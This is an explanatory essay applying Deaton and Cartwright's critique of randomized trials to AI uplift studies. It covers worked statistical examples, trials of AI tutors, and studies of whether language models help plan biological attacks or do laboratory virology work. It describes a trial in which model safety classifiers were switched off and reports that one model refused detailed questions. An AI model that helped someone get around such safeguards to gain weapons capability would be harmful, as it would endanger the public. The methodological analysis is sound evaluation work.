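# Deaton and Cartwright's critique of randomized trials and how far AI uplift studies generalize

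## What randomization does and does not deliver, according to Deaton and Cartwright

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) is an experiment that assigns participants or tasks by chance to a treatment or a control group. The design is best known from drug testing, and economists and other social scientists now use it widely. AI researchers use it for uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system improves or worsens human performance compared with a control condition. People often cite two such studies far beyond their settings. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, reported no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans that teams drew up with and without a language model. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Whether either result holds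 for other people, other tasks or later AI systems depends partly on what a randomized trial can establish.

In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that "any special status for RCTs is unwarranted". They discuss trials in general and do not mention AI. First, they argue that a trial's estimate can be far from the truth even for the people in the trial. Second, a result by itself holds only for the particular people or tasks in the trial, which are seldom a random sample of any wider population. Applying the result elsewhere requires knowledge from outside the trial, such as what conditions the treatment needs in order to work.

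### The model and its central identity

The accuracy argument starts from a simple linear model of what causes an outcome:

Yᵢ = βᵢTᵢ + Σⱼ γⱼxᵢⱼ

Yᵢ is the outcome for person i (or village or hospital ward i). Tᵢ is 1 if that person gets the treatment and 0 if not. βᵢ is the treatment's effect on that person's outcome, which can vary freely from person to person. The x's are all the other causes of the outcome, measured or unmeasured, and each γ is the weight of one of them.

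Nobody can observe βᵢ, because no one is both treated and untreated at the same moment. Its mean over a stated group, the average treatment effect, is easier to get at. In the treated group every Tᵢ is 1, so the average outcome there is β̄₁ + S̄₁, where β̄₁ is the average effect among the treated and S̄₁ is the average combined contribution of all the other causes. Among the controls every Tᵢ is 0, the treatment term drops out, and the average is S̄₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

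Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = β̄₁ + (S̄₁ − S̄₀)

The experimenter calculates the left side and wants the first term on the right. The bracketed term is the net imbalance in everything else that affects the outcome. The derivation does not rely on chance, so the identity holds for any comparison of two groups.

If we could repeat the random assignment endlessly for the same people, the other causes would sometimes favour the treated group and sometimes the controls, and the bracket would average zero. The difference in means is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average over these imagined repetitions. "Unbiased" describes the procedure. As *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* points out, the outcome of a single study is neither biased nor unbiased, though it may well be wrong. A precise estimate is one likely to be close to the true value in a single trial, and an unbiased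 procedure need not give one. In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, their response to critics, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) compare such a procedure to an archer whose aim is unbiased but who always misses, because half the arrows land two feet left of the target and half land two feet right.

To take an invented example, four analysts would score 40, 50, 60 and 90 on a test unaided, and a new tool adds exactly 5 points to anyone's score. An experimenter picks two of them at random to get the tool, and there are six possible pairs.

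| Who gets the tool (score without it) | Mean with tool | Mean of the other two | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| 40 and 60 | 55 | 70 | −15 |
| 50 and 60 | 60 | 65 | −5 |
| 40 and 90 | 70 | 55 | +15 |
| 50 and 90 | 75 | 50 | +25 |
| 60 and 90 | 80 | 45 | +35 |

The six estimates average 5, which is the true effect, but each one is off by at least 10 points and half have the wrong sign.

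Enlarging the trial to a hundred copies of each analyst, and so 200 people per group, cuts the standard deviation of the estimates from about 22 points to about 2. An experimenter who knows roughly how able the analysts are can also reduce the spread by pairing 40 with 50 and 60 with 90, then tossing a coin within each pair. This rules out the two worst draws and leaves the average estimate at 5. Statisticians call this blocking or stratification, and it works only for causes that someone has thought of and measured.

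Deaton and Cartwright argue that the whole value of randomization is that it provides a basis for calculating the standard error, a measure of how large the error is likely to be. They take this argument from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who advocated randomization in agricultural trials. William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery, never accepted Fisher's case and argued that placing treatments deliberately on field plots gave more precise estimates. Deaton and Cartwright think Gosset was right about precision, and that Fisher won because Gosset's layouts offered no comparable basis for inference.

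Deaton and Cartwright also argue that refusing to use prior knowledge is a drawback, sometimes a grave one. Their extreme example is a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns with a dangerous lung condition. Its inventors had already cut mortality from 80 to 20 percent by directed trial and error. The investigators still felt obliged to run a randomized trial, in which the one baby on conventional treatment died and the eleven on the machine lived. In a further trial, four of the ten control babies died, while all nine treated babies lived. Deaton and Cartwright accept that randomization is useful when an audience distrusts the experimenter's prior beliefs or good faith, since it leaves less room for either to influence who gets which treatment.

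Even a perfectly accurate average effect doesn't show how the treatment affected each individual. A trial can recover the average effect because the mean of the individual differences equals the difference between the means. The same is not true of the median effect or the spread of effects. Deaton (2019) points out in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that a positive average implies only that at least one participant benefited, and that most may have gained nothing or ended up worse off.

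### When a few people have very large effects

A wrong standard error is a serious problem if the standard error is the main thing randomization provides. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Deaton and Cartwright show the usual standard error going wrong in a simulated population where the treatment slightly harms most people and helps a few enormously. The effects follow a lognormal curve shifted so that the average is exactly zero, and untreated people all score zero. They draw 100 trial samples at each of five sizes, split each sample at random 1,000 times, and apply the standard t-test to every split. A test at the 5 percent level should reject the true average of zero 5 percent of the time.

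| People per group | True average of zero rejected |
|---|---|
| 25 | 13.5% |
| 50 | 11.2% |
| 100 | 8.7% |
| 200 | 7.1% |
| 500 | 6.1% |

Deaton and Cartwright use a sample of 100 people to show how a single outlier can produce false findings of harm. One person has a treatment effect of 48.3 and the other 99 average −0.51, so the true average for the whole sample is almost exactly zero. If the outlier is assigned to treatment, the estimate is about +0.5, but that one huge score also raises the standard error to about 1, so the result is not statistically significant. If the outlier is assigned to the control group, the large effect never occurs, because that person gets no treatment. The estimate is then about −0.5, and because the remaining scores are close together, the standard error falls to about 0.3 and the test will often show statistically significant harm.

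Deaton and Cartwright think skewed distributions are common when outcomes are measured in money. A few borrowers may build thriving businesses with a small loan that most people waste. In the RAND health insurance experiment, one patient's spending was a very large outlier. Dropping such cases would defeat the purpose of the trial, because they determine whether a program pays for itself. An uplift study would have the same problem if AI access helped a few participants a great deal and most of them little.

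The statistician Stephen Senn did not believe the simulation and reran it in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* (2018), finding an average rejection rate of 4 percent, slightly below the nominal 5. The two results are compatible because they test different hypotheses. Senn assumes the treatment changes nobody's score, while Deaton and Cartwright assume it changes everybody's but the changes cancel out across the population. Senn finds their hypothesis incredible and says that clinical trials are about the patients in them, whose recruitment investigators have little control over.

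The second objection has merit. Some of the excess false rejections in the simulation occur only because the average effect in each trial sample differs from the population's, which is not an error for someone asking only about the sample. The objection that an average effect of exactly zero is implausible matters less, because adding 3 points to every person's effect and testing whether the average is 3 would produce false rejections at the same rate. With 25 people per group, a nominal 95 percent confidence interval therefore misses the population average 13.5 percent of the time, whatever that average is. The simulation also favors trials in one respect, because its trial samples are random draws from the population of interest.

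### What can go wrong after the draw

Everything so far assumes that the groups differ only by chance in the random assignment. The bracketed term averages zero only if nothing after assignment links the treatment to other causes of the outcome. Deaton and Cartwright call the required condition orthogonality, and in their response they insist that random assignment alone does not ensure it.

Blinding is the usual safeguard, because participants who know their group may try harder or give up, and staff who know it may treat or score them differently. Blinding can fail midway. In a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, side effects revealed the treatment to nearly half of the women taking hormones but only a small percentage of those on placebo. Participants in an uplift study can hardly avoid knowing whether they are using an AI system. Graders don't have to know, and Deaton and Cartwright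 consider blind assessment especially important where scoring takes judgment.

People who expect little from a treatment are the most likely to decline it, so those who accept are a selected group. Comparing users with non-users therefore brings back the selection that randomization removed. Comparing everyone by original assignment avoids this and still measures the effect of the offer, but it reveals little about what the treatment would do to the refusers if a later policy compelled them to take it. Dropout has similar consequences when people leave the two groups for different reasons, as does any difference in the time, place or staff that the groups encounter. A larger sample reduces chance imbalances between the groups but does not fix these problems, which arise after assignment.

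### The belief that randomization makes the groups equal

Few statisticians would dispute the identity or the example of the four analysts, but Deaton and Cartwright complain that many people who commission and read trials believe something else. Their main example is a manual on impact evaluation from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, in which Gertler and colleagues (2016) write that readers can be confident of having found a program's true impact because "we have eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might otherwise explain the difference. Deaton and Cartwright rightly call this false. Randomization eliminates those factors on average over infinitely many hypothetical trials, but not necessarily in a single trial. The statement also doesn't mention sample size, so read literally it would apply to a trial with four participants, where none of the six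 draws in the table above balances the groups.

It is easy to make the same mistake about uplift studies. Skill, motivation and previous experience with AI affect how well someone performs. Randomly assigning forty people to two groups does not divide those traits equally, but it makes an imbalance as likely to favour one group as the other and lets the experimenter estimate how much such imbalances typically affect the results.

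Many researchers do check for imbalance, but often with an unsuitable test. Articles commonly open with a table that tests whether the two groups differ significantly in characteristics such as age and income. If assignment was truly random, any such difference is due to chance, so a significant result is a false positive. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the groups differ much on something that strongly affects the outcome. That requires assumptions about causes, which enthusiasts for trials often say they can do without.

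Senn is persuasive on how much to worry about causes nobody has measured. Deaton and Cartwright point out that only one of the human genome's three billion base pairs might matter for a given outcome, and that an imbalance in that one could throw off a trial. Senn replies that this supposes a rare event and then reasons as though it had happened, like calling six sixes in a row likely because the first five dice have already come up six. Hidden causes also affect how much people's outcomes vary within each group, and the standard error already accounts for that variation. Deaton and Cartwright grant that imbalance does not invalidate the standard error. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics but differ over which part of it people need to hear. The manual's wording suggests that some readers do need to hear the part Deaton and Cartwright stress, that imbalance can throw off a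 trial.

### The replies by Imbens, Gelman and Ioannidis

Deaton and Cartwright write that they are "not against RCTs, only magical thinking about them," and they rank no other method above randomization. They accept that a trial may be the best choice for someone who wants an unbiased estimate of the average effect in a particular group, has little background knowledge and can afford one. *Social Science & Medicine* published commentaries alongside the paper, and several commentators accepted most of its points but maintained that trials are still generally the best method available.

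In *Comments On* (2018), the economist Guido Imbens credits randomized experiments, and a wider insistence on explaining how a study separates cause from coincidence, with making empirical economics far more credible than it was before the mid-1980s. He writes that it would be disappointing if the critique pulled economists away from these practices. Deaton and Cartwright answer with a study by the economist Alwyn Young, who reanalysed 2,027 regressions from 53 papers on randomized trials in leading economics journals. For 30 to 40 percent of the individual effects reported as significant, Young could not reject the hypothesis that the treatment had affected no one.

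This disagreement is substantive. Young's figures are strong evidence that published trials overstate the certainty of their results, but they do not settle Imbens's claim, because Young examined only trials and Imbens was comparing economics now with economics forty years ago.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, is much closer to the critics and differs from the paper mostly in emphasis. In a commentary posted beneath Senn's article, he agrees that people overrate randomized trials but attributes the problem to how researchers behave. He says randomization and control do identify a causal effect, for a particular group and subject to sampling error, and that the other weaknesses of trials affect every kind of empirical study. But researchers who stay cautious with observational data "often seem to turn off their brains" once they have randomized.

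Gelman and Senn disagree more deeply. Gelman skipped the first half of the paper because he sees little use for average effects outside the trial. Senn thinks accuracy within the trial is the more serious problem, at least in medicine, because treatment effects probably vary less than patients do. Who is right depends on how much effects vary, which can differ between fields.

John Ioannidis, known for work on the reliability of medical research, called randomized trials "often flawed, mostly useless, clearly indispensable" in the title of a commentary. Deaton and Cartwright say he shares their concerns that assignment may not be truly random, that events after assignment can spoil a trial, and that the effective sample may be ten or a hundred times smaller than the nominal one. He also holds that most inferences from non-randomized data are probably substantially flawed. Deaton and Cartwright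 respond that nobody should draw conclusions from a single dataset of any kind.

Deaton and Cartwright argue that every method of causal inference yields a provably correct conclusion if its assumptions hold. Anyone who calls trials better in general is therefore claiming that their assumptions hold more often, and Deaton and Cartwright want evidence for that case by case. Their logic is sound, but it leaves out a practical difference. An experimenter can personally ensure that assignment is random, whereas a researcher using observational data has to argue that no hidden selection took place. A trial with good blinding and few dropouts therefore starts with an advantage on the narrow question of whether a treatment changed outcomes in the group studied, though the advantage shrinks as blinding fails and participants leave.

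Deaton and Cartwright argue that the advantage of randomization disappears once the question concerns anyone outside the trial. Ioannidis maintains that medical trials agree across settings as long as researchers compare relative effects, such as the percentage by which a drug reduces deaths. Deaton and Cartwright find this hard to believe of medicine and are certain it is false of economics. They also object to calling this agreement "external validity", because the term suggests a quality that good design can build into a study, when whether a result holds somewhere else depends on what that other place is like.

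## What it takes to apply a trial's result somewhere else

A trial result is usually said to have external validity if the same result holds outside the trial. This can mean only that the treatment again has some effect, or that the average treatment effect is again the same size. Deaton and Cartwright consider both versions unhelpful because they allow only a yes-or-no answer. Finding out why a treatment failed in a second place can teach researchers a lot about why it worked in the first, and a treatment that has succeeded in several places may still fail in the next.

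Some uses of a trial need no extrapolation. If a drug worked in one group of patients, it can work, which is worth knowing before asking whether it works equally well in men and women. A donor can learn whether a project achieved its aims in the place where it ran. A trial can also supply a counterexample to a theory. One trial gave very poor families in six countries livestock, training and other support, and found lasting gains everywhere except Honduras, where the chickens families had received died. Many economists had doubted that aid could lift very poor people out of poverty for good. The trial is evidence against that view whether or not the program would work in a seventh country.

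Simple extrapolation means assuming, without further argument, that a trial's result holds in a target setting, which is the people, tasks, tools and time to which someone wants to apply it. In the RAND health insurance experiment, medical spending fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in the share of the bill that patients paid. Deaton and Cartwright describe how this figure became something like a universal constant in health policy debates, although recent studies have failed to replicate it. They accept that some results carry over, but they object to treating this as the default, so that only people who doubt it have to give reasons.

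### Support factors

A television left on can burn a house down, but only with help from something like faulty wiring and nearby tinder. Such conditions are support factors: a treatment needs them in order to have its effect, or they change the size of the effect. Deaton and Cartwright add them to their linear model by writing each person's treatment effect as

βᵢ = θ(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ lists the support factors for person i, and θ(wᵢ) is the treatment's effect on that person. The average treatment effect in a group is the mean of θ(wᵢ) over its members, so two groups have the same average effect if and only if this mean is the same in both.

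A trial's result may not carry over to another group even if the factors that influence it have the same averages in both. Suppose a tool helps only people who have practised with it for at least 80 hours. If everyone on a team has practised for 50 hours, nobody benefits. If half the team has no practice and half has 100 hours, the average is still 50 hours, but half the team benefits.

Results for conditional cash transfers, which pay parents to send their children to school or to a clinic, generalize better in direction than in size. The transfers work only if people like money and do not object too much to schooling or vaccination, and if there are functioning schools and clinics within reach. Many countries meet these conditions, so it is unsurprising that 25 of 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance are positive. But the estimates range from a fall of 8 percentage points to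 a rise of 38, so they are little help to a government trying to predict how much its spending would raise attendance.

A treatment's effect can also depend on who delivers it. An intervention tested in parallel trials in Kenya had smaller effects when the government delivered it than when a nongovernmental organisation did.

A new setting may also need entirely different support factors, or have none that would make the treatment work. Deaton and Cartwright's example is a contraption in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. A flawless trial of the machine would find a real effect, but the finding would be useless to anyone without the machine. Repeating a trial in the same setting doesn't remove the problem. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that learns from long experience to expect food when the farmer arrives, until on Christmas morning he wrings her neck. She didn't understand why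 the farmer fed her, and a randomized trial would have led her to the same conclusion.

### Reweighting and the transport formula

Researchers who know which support factors matter, and have measured them, can adjust a trial's result for a new setting. In reweighting, they compute the effect for each subgroup in the trial, then average those effects, weighting each by the subgroup's share in the new setting.

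In a hypothetical example, an AI coding tool increases the time developers need for tasks on familiar code by 30 percent and reduces it by 20 percent for tasks on unfamiliar code. Without the tool, both kinds of task take equally long.

| Setting | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code | Average change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 80% of tasks | 20% of tasks | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = +20% |
| Another firm | 30% of tasks | 70% of tasks | 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 20 = −5% |

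The tool slows work down in the trial and speeds it up at the other firm, although its effect on each kind of task is the same in both. For simplicity, the example assumes that both kinds of task take equally long without the tool. If unfamiliar tasks took twice as long without it, each would count double, and the average in the trial would be about +13 percent.

Deaton and Cartwright give three conditions for reweighting, and each can fail in this example.

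The weights must account for every genuine support factor and nothing else. Suppose the 30 percent slowdown on familiar code is the average of a 50 percent slowdown for newcomers to the tool and a 10 percent slowdown for an equal number of practised users. A firm with the trial's mix of tasks but only practised users would then see a 4 percent slowdown, not 20 percent. Including an irrelevant factor can also mislead. If the developers in the trial who preferred dark screens happened to work mostly on familiar code, reweighting by screen colour would change the estimate for a firm whose developers had different screen preferences, even if its mix of tasks was the same.

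The factors must also be present in both settings. If the trial had contained only familiar code, no choice of weights could have revealed the 20 percent saving. The same limit applies to anything that stays constant throughout a trial. Deaton and Cartwright give inflation and climate as examples, and in an AI trial the version of the tool is likely to be another.

Finally, the same equation must hold in both settings, so that the same factors produce the same effect. A firm might have the same developers and tasks as the trial and still lose time on every task because it requires two colleagues to check all AI-written code.

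The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a more general theory of when a result carries over. In its simplest form, their transport formula is

P*(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | do(t), z) × P*(z)

where the sum runs over all values of z. P stands for probabilities in the trial population and P* for those in the target population. The expression do(t) means that someone sets the treatment to t, as an experimenter does, instead of merely observing who chose it. The trial supplies the probability of outcome y for each treatment and each value of z, and data from the target population show how common each value of z is. If z is familiarity with the code, this is the calculation in the table. The formula is correct only if people with the same z would respond to the treatment in the same way in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems also cover harder cases, such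 as those in which the treatment itself changes z.

Deaton and Cartwright object that such methods, like reweighting, require a complete and correct account of the causal structure, which randomization allowed the experimenter to do without. In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), Pearl welcomes their stand on the status of trials but is puzzled by how they describe the alternatives. "Complete" does seem too strong. The formula above requires only that z capture every difference between the populations that matters to the outcome, not that we list every cause of the outcome or know the weight of any of them. That is still an assumption about causes, and random assignment within the trial gives no reason to believe it.

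Theory can sometimes supply an effect that a trial did not measure. The RAND health experiment changed the price of care only for a limited period, so patients had a reason to get treatment while it was cheap. Policymakers wanted to know how people would respond to a permanent change. The economist Kenneth Arrow divided time into two periods and wrote the permanent response in the first period as s₁₁ + s₁₂, where s₁₁ is the effect of the first-period price on first-period care and s₁₂ is the effect of the second-period price on that care. The trial measured only s₁₁. But s₂₁, the effect of the first-period price on second-period care, could be estimated from follow-up data, and the standard theory of consumer choice implies that s₁₂ equals s₂₁ once both are adjusted for changes in real income. Arrow could therefore work out the permanent response, provided that patients behave as the theory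 assumes.

### Scaling up, and applying an average to one person

A treatment can have a different effect when everyone gets it. Suppose a trial shows that a new way of using fertilizer raises cocoa yields, and that the farmers who use it earn more than those in the control group. If all cocoa farmers adopt the method, the larger harvest will push down the price. Buyers do not purchase much more cocoa when it gets cheaper, at least in the short run, so farmers' incomes will fall. The trial measured the effect on yields correctly, but it included too few farms to affect the price. Similarly, an AI writing assistant could help one job applicant stand out, but it cannot do that for every applicant to the same job.

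An average can also mislead when applied to a single person or organisation. Deaton and Cartwright criticise the common claim that a treatment works for no one if its average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the coding example, a firm with 40 percent familiar code would see an average change of zero, even though the tool slowed or sped up every task by at least a fifth. An insignificant result may also come from a trial too small to detect a real average effect.

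Deaton and Cartwright imagine two schools, St Joseph's and St Mary's, in a trial of a classroom innovation. The innovation succeeds on average, but St Joseph's judges it a failure. If St Mary's has similar pupils and a similar curriculum, its teachers may learn more by visiting St Joseph's and finding out what went wrong than by relying on the average. The visit could reveal a missing support factor, which the average cannot show, though many researchers would dismiss the visit as anecdote.

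### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials published in 2026 reached different conclusions about AI tutors, and the questions above help compare them. Education researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classes within each school and grade to use Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared device, then joined a class discussion. Teachers in both groups had the same training.

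*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial randomly assigned whole grades within each school to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The students were below grade level and used the software in daily remedial sessions.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which instructors would add an AI assistant to their course websites. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that the provost wanted the study done before the university offered the assistant to all 40,000 students.

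| Trial | Control group | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | Curriculum-based test, scored without knowledge of groups | +0.26 SD after eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Usual remedial sessions, with other practice software in 14 of 18 schools | The district's regular mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per school year |
| Maryland | The same or similar courses without the assistant | Final course grades | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course; −0.29 SD across all courses |

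Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Sierra Leone trial runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, and the difference between its result and the Tennessee trial's is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Use of the tutors differed greatly. Classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, more than the researchers had asked for, because teachers built their lessons around it. In Tennessee, 96 percent of the students whose messages Oreopoulos and Low analysed wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without any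 AI. The Tennessee trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when schools make a tutor available in this way, but we can't learn much from it about how the tutor would affect students who used it. The AI's contribution is just as hard to isolate in Sierra Leone, where the treatment also included working in pairs and a new lesson format.

The students also differed. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation of initial mathematical skill. The Tennessee students began about two-thirds of a standard deviation below their schools' average. Crudely reweighting the Sierra Leone result for such students gives 0.26 − 0.67 × 0.195, or about 0.13 SD. This is close to the 0.14 SD that Oreopoulos and Low estimate for a full year of participation in the second year of their trial, but the match means little because their first-year estimate was close to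 zero and they found no clear sign that the effect varied with prior achievement. The calculation also treats eight weeks of teacher-led lessons in a country short of qualified teachers as equivalent to a year of remedial practice in Tennessee, which violates the condition that the same equation govern both settings.

Low use of the assistant cannot easily explain the Maryland result. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that so little use should have produced an effect near zero. If the whole 0.29 SD drop across all courses had come from using the assistant, the average user would have lost about 1.9 SD, which is hard to believe.

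Something else must account for most of the drop. With only 30 instructors, chance could easily have given one group the stricter graders or the harder courses, which is the imbalance that Deaton and Cartwright warn about. Instructors also knew whether their classes had the assistant, and may have taught or graded differently because of it. Liu and colleagues found that participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD and suggest that the assistant may have displaced this work, but participation could also have fallen because instructors set fewer online activities. The assistant also wasn't much of a tutor, because it answered questions directly by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term.

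A fourth trial makes it unlikely that AI simply harms university students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors designed the AI tools, and learning was measured by assessments that students could not complete with AI, mostly supervised paper exams. Either difference might explain the opposite sign. Final grades can include homework and participation, so a fall in grades doesn't necessarily mean that students learned less.

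Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university was still holding off on a wider release in October 2026. That release would closely match the trial, with the same campus and the same assistant. But the researchers recruited the 30 instructors instead of drawing them at random, and instructors who set the assistant to guide students might get a different result from those who leave it on its default.

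## RAND's 2024 study of biological attack planning and later uplift trials

The University of Maryland could test its AI assistant on the kind of students who would later use it, but researchers cannot recruit terrorists to test whether AI helps them plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment at RAND in which teams of researchers played the attackers.

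### Design and scores

The main experiment had 12 teams of three people, which RAND called cells. Each of the four scenarios described an imaginary group's aims and resources, and three cells worked on it. One cell had only the internet, another had the internet and language model A, and the third had the internet and language model B. RAND identified the models, which were current in summer 2023, only by these letters. It chose at random which cells got a model. Each cell had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

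Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, judged the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss the highest and lowest scores, and then scored the plans again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a viability score, the square root of their product, which penalizes a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. For example, a plan with 5.50 for biology and 4.75 for operations got √(5.50 × 4.75), or 5.11.

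| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the average for the internet-only cells. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND classed as satisfactory.

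RAND also ran three extra cells on the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third cell knew language models very well but lacked experience in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score is not strictly comparable with the others, because only four experts judged the plan and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

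Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to a model. This is plausible, since scores within one scenario varied by four points. But RAND ran no internet-only cells with the same make-up as the extra cells, so nobody can tell from these scores whether a model helps unskilled teams more than skilled ones, or helps them at all.

### What the scores can rule out

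The 12 scores in the table are enough to work out how uncertain the difference is, although the calculation that follows is not RAND's. The scores have a variance of 0.34 among the four internet-only cells and 0.99 among the eight cells with a model, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) ≈ 0.46

A t-test that allows for unequal variances reproduces RAND's p-value and gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.25 to +0.80. Comparing cells only with others in the same scenario gives a slightly wider interval, from about −1.4 to +1.0. With so few cells, both intervals depend heavily on the assumption that scores are roughly normally distributed.

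The trial therefore could not exclude a moderate gain. An extra 0.80 points would lift the average internet-only plan from 3.52 to 4.32, moving it from the range RAND labelled untenable into the one it labelled problematic. Even if the true gain from the models were 1.4 points, a trial of this size would miss it about one time in five. The result is, however, evidence against an average gain of two points or more for teams like these.

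One weak or strong team can noticeably shift such a small comparison. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and RAND suspected that it had underperformed. If it had matched the average of the other three internet-only teams, the estimated effect would have been −0.40 instead of −0.22. Deaton and Cartwright warn about this kind of chance imbalance, which made RAND's estimate imprecise even though it was unbiased.

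Mouton and colleagues claimed much more than "no significant difference". They concluded that attack planning "currently lies beyond" the models' "capability frontier as assistive tools". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes an even broader conclusion from RAND's report and press release, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

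A p-value of 0.64 from such a small trial supports neither conclusion. The low scores are better evidence for the first, since no team with a model wrote a satisfactory plan. But no team without a model did either, and the teams themselves may be the reason. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that the study design may have kept them from developing a workable plan. Either problem could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. They also say they did not measure how far the models fell short, and they recommend testing more models with more researchers.

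RAND later published a very different assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. The two assessments can both be correct because Brent and McKelvey discuss later models and reason from historical cases rather than a new trial.

### From RAND's teams to real attackers

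The 2024 result is a guide to the danger from real attackers with current models only if the relevant support factors match those in the study, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

RAND suggested that each main cell include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models. A lone amateur would have less expertise, and a professional biologist might have much more. Real cases may involve professionals. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. An average over eight cells could also look reassuring when the risk is serious, because an attack takes only one group that benefits greatly.

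The participants were also doing a job with a time limit. A committed group could work for years, but would have to do so in secret and might struggle to find competent members. It is hard to say whether these differences would make a model more or less useful to such a group.

Safeguards also affected the result, because Model A refused many detailed questions and its users fell back on ordinary web searches. RAND therefore measured the effect of models with their 2023 safeguards, which may differ from the effect of the same models without them.

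Finally, the experts judged written plans, and a model that adds little to a plan might still help someone with the laboratory work, which Mouton and colleagues expected to be harder than the planning. A model might also improve a plan without helping in the laboratory.

### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Active Site, tested laboratory work directly. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the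 models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) achieved. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

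Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference is significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished early, but attendance comes after assignment, so selection may distort this comparison. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

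To make better use of the sparse data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI raises success on a "typical" task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They present this as a benchmark for policy that probably excludes effects above 2.6. But the estimate is for hypothetical tasks and people outside the trial, and it assumes they come from the same distribution as the trial's five tasks and 153 volunteers. Deaton and Cartwright say randomization cannot justify this kind of assumption. Elsewhere, Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and that participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

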